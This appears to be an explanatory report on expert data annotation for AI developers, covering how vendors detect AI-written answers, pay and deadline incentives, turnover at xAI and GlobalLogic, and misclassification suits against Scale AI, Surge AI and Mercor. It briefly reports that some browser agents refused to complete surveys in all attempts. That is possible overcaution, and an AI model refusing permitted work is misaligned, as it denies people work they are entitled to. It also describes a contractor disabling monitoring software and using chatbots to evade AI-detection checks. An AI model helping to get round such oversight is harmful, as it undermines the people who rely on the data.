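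Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some.

None of these studies measured specialists at expert networks. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI, but we can't tell from the number caught how many use it. A chemist earning $60 an hour has more to lose than someone earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey, but can also save hours by using a chatbot.

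### How vendors look for AI use

Text classifiers such as ZeroGPT estimate whether a model wrote a passage. The program in the 2023 experiment was at least 97 percent accurate in tests, but it had to detect only one chatbot's work on one task. GPTZero, a general-purpose classifier, detected 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries. Newer classifiers become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text, according to research cited by Velutharambath and colleagues.

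Cox obtained a document that bans such tools on OpenAI projects because they "are not reliable". It instructs reviewers to judge the overall pattern and not to tell annotators what raised suspicion. Reviewers also look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work.

Speed can be a misleading clue to AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Human judgement was useful but imperfect. Two raters suspected six people whom the other evidence had not flagged, and cleared 11 whom it had flagged.

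That other evidence came mainly from copying and pasting. A single paste is weak evidence, since 31 percent of participants had copied or pasted something at least once. Xu and Malkin flagged people who either copied the survey's text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted at least once per open-ended question. A similar rule could wrongly flag an honest chemist, who might write equations in another program and paste in every solution. It would also miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Retyping saves little time in a short survey, but it takes only minutes for a problem that would otherwise take four hours.

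AI agents that control a web browser leave different traces. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Claude's agent filled in answers without producing the usual keyboard or paste records, and their absence was a clue. Gemini's agent refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts, and Claude's refused in all 30 attempts where the survey asked people not to use AI. Newer agents may behave differently.

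Follow-up questions can help too. Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball. About 80 percent of the suspected AI answers called it a sphere or spherical, while most other people said "round" or "circle". Annotators will soon learn to avoid this kind of trap. A short conversation would be more informative with a chemist. The reviewer could ask why the pH in the acid problem isn't 8, then whether the water would still matter if the acid were a hundred times more concentrated (it barely would). A chemist who used a chatbot but understands the solution would pass, so the conversation is a better test of expertise than of whether the chemist followed the rules.

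The textual clues don't work if the annotator only ticks a box. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead compare workers' answers with one another and with a model's. If two graders both reject an answer that the model accepts, their agreement suggests they noticed something the model missed. If their answers agree only as much as the model's answers would predict, there is less evidence that they did any work of their own.

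Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. If a lawyer repeatedly chooses the wrong options that models favoured in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, their work deserves a closer check. But people can also be drawn to those options without using AI. If a chatbot used the common shortcut in the acid problem, all three chemists who wrote 6.96 on their own would appear to have copied its answer.

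### When most of the accused are innocent

Even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest people than cheats when cheating is rare. Suppose 1,000 contractors work on a project, and a check flags 80 percent of those who break the rules by using AI and 10 percent of those who don't. The last column shows the results if everyone flagged goes through a second, independent check with the same accuracy.

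| Contractors who use AI | AI users flagged | Honest people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged | Innocent share after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% | 23% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 23% | 4% |
| 80% | 640 | 20 | 3% | 0.4% |

A vendor that doesn't know how common AI use is can't know how many of its accusations are false. A second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two programs that react to tidy, formal prose will both flag the same careful writer. Research cited by Xu and Malkin suggests that people have started to use more of the words that chatbots use often.

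False alarms add up when a vendor checks every item. Suppose a check wrongly flags 2 percent of honest problems, independently of one another. A contractor who writes 25 problems then has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and an employee who writes 100 has an 87 percent chance. Dismissing people after one flag would therefore be especially bad for a small team, so the advice to judge the overall pattern is sensible.

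Contractors are sometimes banned by mistake. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that spreadsheets Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link labelled some contractors as "cheating", and that other files named people who had been "mistakenly banned". A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that hundreds of people who followed the rules lost their accounts and earnings without an explanation or a chance to appeal, though it presents only one side of the dispute.

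Academic researchers also act on uncertain evidence. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-generated answers, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. A researcher who decides wrongly can leave a worker unpaid and throw away valid data.

Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for cheats to adapt, but it also leaves honest people with nothing specific to answer. A vendor could invite everyone it flags to a 20-minute conversation about their work, without having to reveal which clue prompted it. In the 5 percent case, talking to all 135 people would take 90 hours, counting both the contractors' and the interviewers' time. If the vendor dismissed them all instead, replacing the 95 innocent chemists would take 380 hours for the trial problems alone.

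### Whether employees do the same

It isn't clear whether employees use AI less than contractors do. Nine of the 155 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it, so a good job and an advanced education don't rule it out. This wasn't cheating, because the survey hadn't asked them not to use AI, but it suggests that the habit has become ordinary.

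An employer has more ways than a contractor network to prevent undeclared use of AI. It can block chatbots on company computers and keep successive drafts, although neither stops someone from using a chatbot on a phone. Colleagues can ask about a solution over lunch. A dismissed employee loses a salary and perhaps health insurance, and can't easily return under another name the way some Bulba contractors reportedly did. Dismissal is a weaker threat to tutors whose contracts end in two months anyway.

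Employees with easy access to the developer's own model can also paste its answers into the training data. A chemist who does this reinforces the mistakes they were hired to correct. The developer therefore needs a clear rule about using its own model, as well as its competitors' models.

### Allowing some AI use

Mercor says that its contracts prohibit using AI models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. On OpenAI projects, the document Cox obtained forbids reviewers from using even AI translation or the writing tool Grammarly. A total ban is simple to explain, but it treats someone who uses AI to correct their grammar like someone who copies an entire solution from it. It also makes the work harder for a good chemist who writes English as a second language.

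Bans and obstacles reduce AI use without eliminating it. In the 2023 follow-up with 720 people, asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 28 to 16 percent. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Blocking paste also removes one of the best signs of AI use.

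Banning AI can lower quality. In the follow-up, AI-written summaries kept 40 percent of the important keywords, compared with 31 percent for human ones, although the AI-written summaries were more alike. Among the summaries classed as human, those by people who had been told directly not to use AI kept fewer keywords. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating. But if the purpose is to find out what a model doesn't know, a chemist's clumsy answer may be more useful than a polished one from another model.

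For some labelling tasks, a model may be as good as a person. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with three doctoral students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and crowd workers agreed with the students less. The students were the researchers themselves, and every task had only two possible labels, so the result doesn't extend to writing hard chemistry problems. But it suggests that a developer could openly use models for some simple labels and save its experts for texts the models disagree on.

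In *RubricBench*, 18 percent of the criteria in model-written rubrics got the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10 percent in human-written ones. Rubrics that models wrote for themselves also performed 24.1 points worse than human rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that reduces this gap to 0.3 points by learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Models may therefore be able to draft good criteria if someone can reliably decide which answer in each pair is better.

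A workable policy for the chemistry order would let chemists use AI to correct their English or format equations, but not to solve the problem or decide the grade. They could ask a model to criticise the rubric after saving their own solution, so that the model couldn't influence it. The project would record the model's name and the text before and after its changes, and use an unrelated model for automated grading. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the two models would still share some errors.

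The policy can't rely on honesty alone. In the 2023 follow-up, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. In Xu and Malkin's study, every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting had made the researchers suspicious, even though they were told that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. Recording permitted AI use automatically inside the annotation software would reduce reliance on self-reporting, but chemists would use the built-in model only if it were about as good as the chatbots they could open in their browser.

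## Pay, deadlines and keeping trained people

Pay and deadlines affect how closely chemists follow such a policy. If a chemist needs four hours to solve a problem properly but the target is three, they have a reason to skip the final check or use a chatbot.

### Rewarding speed when nobody can measure care

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly. A worker's attention is limited, so rewarding one part draws attention away from the rest. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist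 and workers respond strongly to incentives.

In the hypothetical chemistry order, suppose a chemist spends three of the four hours per problem writing and solving it and one hour checking the answer and rubric. Suppose also that the check cuts the share of problems that are wrong from 20 percent to 5 percent. (These numbers are invented.) The developer can count the problems a chemist submits but can't see whether the chemist checked them. The table shows what a chemist earns in a 40-hour week.

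| Pay | With the check (10 problems) | Without the check (13.3 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| $60 an hour | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $240 per problem | $2,400 | $3,200 |
| $60 an hour, with at most three hours paid per problem | $1,800 | $2,400 |

With plain hourly pay, the chemist loses no money by checking. With pay per problem, a chemist who skips the check earns an extra $800 a week, and the share of wrong problems rises fourfold. The last row is nominally hourly pay but adds a target time. A careful chemist then works ten unpaid hours a week, so the incentive to skip the check is much the same as with pay per problem.

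The developer could also try to encourage care by fining chemists for each error a reviewer finds. Skipping the check adds about 2.2 wrong problems a week. If reviewers catch half of them, the fine would have to be about $740 per error, three times the pay for the problem, to cancel the $800 gain from skipping. Even a careful chemist would lose about $185 a week on average, mostly in rare and unpredictable deductions.

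Few people would accept that risk without higher pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the extra pay needed for a single measure is ½rα²σ², where α is how strongly pay depends on the measure, σ² is the variance of its random error, and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. Doubling the strength of the incentive quadruples this cost. Rewarding care strongly is therefore expensive when the measure of care is poor. An employer that doesn't reward care should weaken the reward for speed too.

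Bonuses work better when someone can check the result, as with GPQA's questions, which already had intended answers. A developer could also give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. One person could tag topics and format equations for a fixed price per item, while another wrote reference answers for an hourly wage.

The model is also an argument for employing people directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why a magazine might pay a freelancer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also cite research on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives when some of the work was hard to measure. None of this evidence comes from data annotation. A fixed wage also works only if people do a fair amount of work without a bonus, because the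 developer pays an employee the same whether they do the check or skip it.

### Target times at Mercor

Mercor paid its contractors by the hour, but many also had target times. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up and replaced them with new recruits.

Mercor tracked workers' time with Insightful, a program that recorded everything they did on the computer. The company could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and after a few minutes without typing, workers were prompted to say whether they had been working. Data companies say they need this software to count hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. But typing is a poor measure of expert work. A chemist who spends twenty minutes working out on paper why the pH can't be 8 would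 look less busy than one who retypes a chatbot's answer.

One retail expert had to write requests for analytics dashboards that a model couldn't fulfil. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. The shorter deadline encouraged her to use chatbots, which the Insightful software was supposed to prevent. She switched Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request too hard for them. Then she had another chatbot check whether the request sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human.

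Another contractor, a television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris, turned the clock off when he exceeded the target and kept working unpaid. He had seen colleagues mention on the project's chat channel that a task had taken too long, and the next day they were gone. Unrecorded hours also mislead the vendor. If a task takes five hours and the contractor records three and a half, the target looks reasonable, and the next one may be even shorter.

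Some projects didn't have enough work for all their contractors. Managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and contractors stopped what they were doing to claim them before they ran out. This favours whoever is free over whoever knows the subject best, so a chemist who is teaching a class at the time gets no work.

Mercor also cut pay between projects. In November 2025 it ended the Instagram tagging project for Meta, which workers had expected to last until the end of the year. It then invited them to Nova, the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* also reported that contractors who lost the Meta work were offered a similar project for less money. Nova had no visible team leaders, and Mercor had removed the help channels and the ability to message colleagues directly. Even careful workers couldn't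 easily find out whether they had to repeat the old assessments.

A Mercor spokesperson replied that this is project-based contract work, which "can extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her reply describes the contract fairly but doesn't address whether three and a half hours were enough to do the task well.

Dzieza's interviewees weren't a random sample, and most used false names because they feared retaliation. Those who joined Mercor early described good pay and human supervisors who answered questions, and one playwright was making $10,000 a month. Still, the workers came from several professions, and their accounts agree on how conditions changed.

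Mercor's own employees were under pressure too. Gazetteer SF reported that some teams worked until 2 a.m. to meet unrealistic deadlines. Mercor said it had started tying bonuses to individual performance. If Mercor judges performance mainly by on-time delivery, project managers have the same reason as contractors to neglect what the company can't measure.

### Why developers stop and restart projects

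A developer often doesn't know exactly what data it needs until it has tried some. People across the industry described the usual sequence to Dzieza:

1. The developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists.
2. The chemists produce a first batch, and work stops while the developer sees how the data affects the model.
3. The developer asks for something slightly different, such as only organic chemistry, and the vendor removes everyone without the right background.
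4. The new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor assumed when it quoted a price, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the target times.
5. Work stops again while the developer tests the second batch. It may then order more, change its mind or go to another vendor.

Pauses in the work are partly a form of quality control. A developer that tests the first 200 of 1,000 chemistry problems can find a bad instruction before it affects the other 800. It can also find that the model has improved enough to need different data.

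Suppose a vendor quotes a price based on four hours per problem, and the developer then asks for a reasoning trace that takes another hour. At $60 an hour, wages for 1,000 problems rise by $60,000. If the developer won't pay the difference, the vendor can accept a smaller profit, cut the hourly rate to $48 or keep the four-hour target. Keeping the target costs the vendor nothing at first, but any loss of accuracy ends up in the developer's data.

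Stumpers cause a similar problem because they get harder to write as the models improve. A linguist used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he struggled to finish one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. Everyone else on the project had slowed down too. A manager who looks only at output could mistake the slowdown for laziness.

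A two-week pause costs a vendor very little if its chemists are contractors, because they go unpaid. Ten employees at $60 an hour would cost $48,000 over the same two weeks, although they could use the time to train or recheck earlier problems. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that developers don't tell vendors their plans, so vendors don't tell their workers what to expect. Some contractors find other work during the pause, and the vendor then has to train replacements.

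Waiting for work is common even on projects that continue. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 66 percent spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. Only 30 percent were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median wage was $15 an hour, so few of the respondents were specialists like the chemists in the order.

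### Fifteen-minute timers at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic's raters for Google were mostly employees, but they described similar deadlines. The Guardian reporter Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers for a September 2025 article, which Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One woman said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 after about six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words, sometimes longer.

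Halving a task's time limit more than halves the time for checking, because reading takes as long as before. If a task has two 500-word answers and the rater reads 250 words a minute, reading takes four minutes. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 then reduces the time left for checking facts and deciding on a rating from 26 minutes to 11, or by 58 percent. A rater who falls behind can save time most easily by looking up fewer claims, which doesn't show on the completed form.

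Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in autumn 2024, received less than a week of training. Managers told her to put quality before quantity, then criticised her for taking an hour on a task. Two months later, she says, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about.

From December 2024, Google no longer let contractors working on its Gemini models skip a prompt because they lacked the expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The notes could be useful if someone sends those prompts to a specialist, but a rating from someone who doesn't understand the subject can still be averaged with the others.

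An earlier article, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, reported a similar complaint about the instructions for Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Raters were to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, without "a rigorous fact check". One training example asked them to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, more than half of the workers with an estimated time per task felt this was often too short to do the task accurately. 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union was campaigning for better conditions for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may be too high for data workers as a whole.

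Google told Bansal that ratings are one of many measures it combines to judge how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact" its algorithms or models. Even if that is true, hurried ratings can mislead the people who decide whether a new model is better. If raters stop looking up claims, a model that states mistakes confidently may score as well as one that gets the facts right.

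GlobalLogic also seems to have given up some experience to save money. Outlook Business, citing a Wired investigation, reported that full-time super-raters initially earned $28 to $32 an hour, and that the company later hired new ones through other contractors for $18 to $22. According to Bansal's interviewees, GlobalLogic had 25 super-raters in 2023 and grew the team to almost 2,000. Layoffs in 2025 then cut the total number of raters, including generalists, to about 1,500. With that much turnover, many of the people applying the guidelines must have been new to them.

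### xAI's tutors

xAI's tutors worked for the developer itself, but many of them didn't stay long either. Just before the cuts of September 2025, staff had to take skills tests that were supposed to determine their future roles, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*. The company then dismissed about 500 people, a third of its annotation team.

Most of them were generalists who moved between projects on video, audio, long pieces of writing and Grok's personality. xAI told staff by email that it would expand its specialist team faster and no longer needed most of its generalists. Business Insider reported that the remaining tutors would move into specialties ranging from science and finance to memes and safety.

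xAI cut off the dismissed tutors' access to its systems immediately, as Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* recounted, although it continued to pay them. This protects confidential data, but it also meant that nobody could ask them to finish a half-written rubric or explain an odd decision in an old one. For up to two and a half months, the company was paying people whose knowledge it could no longer easily use.

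A subject test doesn't measure how well someone knows a developer's rules. A generalist who fails a chemistry test may still know why the team stopped giving points for a "full explanation". Switching to specialists is reasonable when the model already handles general questions well, but a developer that switches in a single evening loses what the generalists have learned about its rules.

xAI announced that it would increase its specialist team tenfold. In March 2026, it was looking for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). By 3 June it had paused the hiring of specialists. A week later, Bloomberg Law reported that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service, would take over the team from Diego Pasini, who had been at xAI for a year and a half.

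The pause was partial or temporary. On 8 June, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, described a new advertisement for Chinese-language tutors. In September, xAI was looking for humanities tutors at $35 to $75 an hour (*AI Tutor*, 2026).

Job advertisements don't show how many people a company hires. The "hundreds of experts" reported in June 2026 would fit tenfold growth only if the specialist team had been very small nine months earlier. Either way, a tutor who joined xAI for stability might not have found it.

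In August 2026, Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would train on company data and that they would be its "parents", as Hong (2026) reported in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*. An engineer's ordinary work has an advantage over paid annotation because nobody rushes it to meet an annotator's target time. But the engineer wrote it for colleagues who could ask questions, so it may contain unexplained shortcuts, and nobody has checked it as a reference answer.

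### What a developer gains by keeping people

The most obvious saving is in training. xAI's earlier chemistry listing included two weeks (80 hours) of training, which costs $4,800 per person at $60 an hour, not counting the trainer's pay. The table shows the total for ten full-time chemists and for forty part-time contractors.

| Who receives two weeks of training | Total cost | Cost per problem |
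|---|---|---|
| Ten employees, for this order only | $48,000 | $48 |
| Ten employees who stay for a year (48 weeks) | $48,000 | $10 |
| Forty contractors, for this order only | $192,000 | $192 |

Training each contractor for two weeks would cost almost as much as writing the problems, so a network has a strong reason to keep training short. One of Dzieza's interviewees received an offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed.

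People also learn by doing the work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each chemist makes mistakes in 20 percent of the first ten problems they write and 8 percent of later ones. Ten employees who write 100 problems each would produce 92 flawed problems. Forty contractors who write 25 each would produce 128. If the project pauses halfway and all forty leave, forty new people have to learn the same lessons, and the total rises to 176. A network can avoid many of these extra mistakes by inviting the same contractors back, if they are still available.

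Among other things, they learn to apply the guidelines to cases the guidelines don't mention. In the acid problem, someone may ask whether an answer of 6.95 should get partial credit if the method is right and the error comes from rounding. In-house tutors can take the question to the engineers and write down the decision for everyone. The manager in xAI's *Human Data Manager* (2026) listing would work between the engineers and tutors, measure whether the data improves the model, and "prioritize quality over quantity". The onboarding specialist SpaceXAI wanted to hire would be new tutors' main contact for questions and arrange further training where they had gaps.

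These advertisements describe what the company wants, which may differ from what its tutors get. One Mercor contractor described very different help to Dzieza, saying that when contractors carefully explained a problem and asked for guidance, managers might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment."

A settled team can also hold calibration meetings, in which several people grade the same answers separately and then discuss why their grades differ. The discussion can reveal an ambiguous rule that needs rewriting. GlobalLogic had consensus meetings for raters who disagreed, but one worker told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli, whom Bansal also interviewed, warned that people with more cultural capital or motivation can sway such decisions.

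It helps to save everyone's first grade before the meeting and to ask for reasons before anyone knows who gave which grade. The developer should calculate agreement from those first grades, because one forceful member can make a team appear to agree perfectly in its final grades.

Experience is less valuable when the rules keep changing. GlobalLogic workers complained that their guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. One rater, Rachael Sawyer, described a change in early 2025 that let the model repeat a racial slur if the user had already used it, but not introduce one. A rater who had learned the old instruction might keep marking such answers down out of habit. Google said its policy on hate speech hadn't changed.

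### How a settled team can go wrong

Standards can also drift while the rules stay the same. Chemists who see many long answers may come to expect length, or a team under pressure to deliver may start letting small errors pass. Measuring how often people agree won't reveal the drift if everyone's standards shift in the same direction.

A manager can detect a change in grading standards by mixing old answers into new work. Suppose the team regrades 50 answers from six months ago, and the average score rises from 7.0 to 7.4 out of 10. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average change is 1/√50, or about 0.14. A rise of 0.4 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show which standard was better, so someone has to read the answers whose scores changed most.

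Full-time tutors may also get tired of writing ten similar problems a week, month after month. Contractors can tire too, since many do this work after another job, and one of Dzieza's interviewees described spending several 16-hour days producing documents for an invented company. A manager could compare accuracy on gold items at the start and end of a shift. If accuracy falls, alternating between writing and grading may help more than a warning about carelessness.

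Staff can lose touch with their profession too. A chemist who left the laboratory two years ago may not know current methods, while a contractor who still works in one does. A team that talks to the engineers every day may also learn to write what the engineers like. The developer can guard against both problems by paying a practising outside chemist to re-solve a sample of the problems without seeing the team's instructions.

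### Testing a deadline before imposing it

The workers' accounts make it plausible that short deadlines reduce quality, but none of them compares error rates before and after a target changed. A developer could measure the effect by giving each chemist a three-hour target on a random half of the problems and a five-hour target on the rest, then having reviewers check the results without knowing which target applied. Because every chemist works under both targets, differences in skill largely cancel out.

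If the shorter target raises the error rate from 5 to 20 percent, as skipping the check did in the earlier example, inspecting 100 problems from each half gives about a 91 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If the rate rises only from 10 to 15 percent, that chance is about 19 percent, and inspecting all 1,000 problems would increase it only to about 67 percent. A small trial can therefore detect a deadline that greatly increases errors, but it may easily miss one that adds 50 wrong answers to an order of 1,000.

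The same design works for testing feedback. After each gold item, half of the graders could see an explanation of their mistakes and the other half only a score, before both groups grade new items. Pay is harder to test this way because contractors compare rates, and those on the lower rate might work less carefully out of resentment. A fairer test would pay everyone the same hourly rate and vary only the bonus for problems that pass an independent check.

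## How employment law limits the supervision of contractors

A network that trains its chemists, sets target times and watches their screens may get better data, but it also creates evidence that the chemists are its employees. US federal law guarantees a minimum wage and overtime pay to employees but not to independent contractors, as Reed Smith's *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification* (2026) explains. A company that misclassifies employees as contractors can owe unpaid wages, penalties and interest.

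A client can specify what a contractor produces. It can ask for a rubric worth ten points and reject one worth nine, just as a homeowner can tell a plumber where the sink should go. Controlling how the contractor works, for example by setting a chemist's hours and the order of the steps, is closer to managing an employee. The distinction is blurry for expert data because a request for a reasoning trace describes the product but also tells the chemist how to work.

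### Three legal tests

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To show otherwise, the company must prove all three of the following, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by a law firm that represents workers:

1. The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
2. The work is outside the company's usual business.
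3. The worker has an established independent business of the same kind.

Only the first part depends on supervision. A network that sells expert data could fail the second even if it never instructed its chemists, because it sells the problems they write. It might argue that its business is recruitment, but that argument is weaker if it also runs the projects and inspects the results. A chemist who runs a consulting firm might satisfy the third part, while a lecturer who writes problems at weekends probably wouldn't. California applies an older, more flexible test to some licensed professionals, including practising lawyers, though writing rubrics may not count as practising law.

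The federal test is looser and less stable. Foley & Lardner's *Reclassifying Employees to Independent Contractors Just Became Easier* (2026) counted three changes in five years. The latest version, which the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced on 19 November, replaces the 2024 rule on 22 January 2027. Workers are contractors if they are in business for themselves, and employees if they depend economically on a company for work. The two "core" factors are how much the company controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through initiative or investment. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production can also count. Actual practice matters more than what the contract allows.

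If a network pays a chemist $60 an hour for a six-week project, the chemist's skill and the short duration suggest contractor status. The core factors may suggest employee status, because the chemist can earn more only by working longer and the network may control much of the work. The federal rule doesn't override stricter state laws.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people who work through a digital platform are employees if there are signs that the platform controls their work. The company then has to prove otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). California presumes employment without first requiring signs of control. Most of the debate about the directive is about drivers and couriers, but it also covers online work, so it would probably apply to an expert network with contractors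 in Europe.

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only EU countries to write the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), citing EUobserver, reported that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. Germany and Denmark hadn't published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Existing national law still applies in the countries that missed the deadline, and it can also be strict. For example, Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees.

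A chemist doing the same work might therefore be an employee in San Francisco, a contractor in Houston and a presumed employee in Milan. A network that recruits in all three cities has to supervise people differently in each or follow the strictest rules everywhere.

### The suits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Steve McKinney, a former contributor to Scale AI's projects, sued Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, that Scale cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and that it moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the suit, also claims that the software recorded every keystroke.

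Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. According to King & Siegel, it covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Scale still denies liability, and the settlement doesn't establish whether the contributors were employees.

The US Department of Labor investigated whether Scale complied with federal wage law but dropped the investigation in 2025, according to a source quoted in TechCrunch's *The Department of Labor just dropped its investigation into Scale AI*. Dropping the investigation was not a finding in Scale's favour, and California's test for contractor status would have been harder for the company to meet.

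Clarkson filed a similar suit against Surge AI in May 2025. It accuses Surge of deliberately misclassifying annotators and gaining a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The complaint also alleges that Surge very closely controls how and when people work, and does not pay them for the extensive training and testing they must finish before a project, according to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*.

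Specialists may have a stronger wage claim over unpaid training than over a short target time. The careful chemist in the earlier example made $45 an hour even with the three-hour target, well above any US minimum wage, while a recruit earns nothing for a week of unpaid training.

The suit against Mercor, filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026, alleges that the company classified more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*), where a private arbitrator would decide it instead of the court. If each worker had to arbitrate separately, a win for one might do little for the others.

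None of the three cases has led to a reported ruling on whether the workers were employees, so the descriptions of control remain allegations.

### How four quality practices affect a worker's status

Mandatory onboarding is stronger evidence of control when it teaches chemists how to work and not just what to deliver. An hour on the format of a rubric creates little legal risk, but two weeks of training at fixed hours would be hard to reconcile with the claim that a chemist runs an independent business. Long training also gives the network a reason to keep the chemist longer, and a more permanent relationship is another sign of employment under the federal test.

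Continuous screenshots reveal how someone works, so they bear directly on the first part of California's test and on control under the other two tests. A network can defend screen tracking as a way to check the hours it pays for, though clients pay lawyers by the hour without monitoring their screens.

Tracking workers can break privacy law whether they are employees or contractors. A suit filed in April 2026 alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, according to Law in Action. In October, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Scale's Outlier platform, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reported. The complaints concern third-party tracking, unanswered data requests and repeated identity checks. Such checks are also one of the better defences against the sale of accounts.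 Scale says it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent to them. The Platform Work Directive also bans processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, so a network couldn't use typing patterns to guess when a contractor is frustrated.

Time targets are less of a problem when they are ordinary delivery dates than when they limit paid hours. If the network pays for at most three hours per problem, a chemist who takes five hours works two of them unpaid, but one who finishes in two earns nothing extra. The chemist can make a loss but not a profit, which hardly resembles running a business. A negotiated fixed price would allow both profit and loss, but it would also reward chemists for skipping the final check.

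A client can always stop ordering from a supplier whose work is bad, but dismissing contractors for low scores looks most like employment when managers continually score how people work and can remove them at any time. The directive also allows only a human to decide to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Workers can ask for human review of significant automated decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

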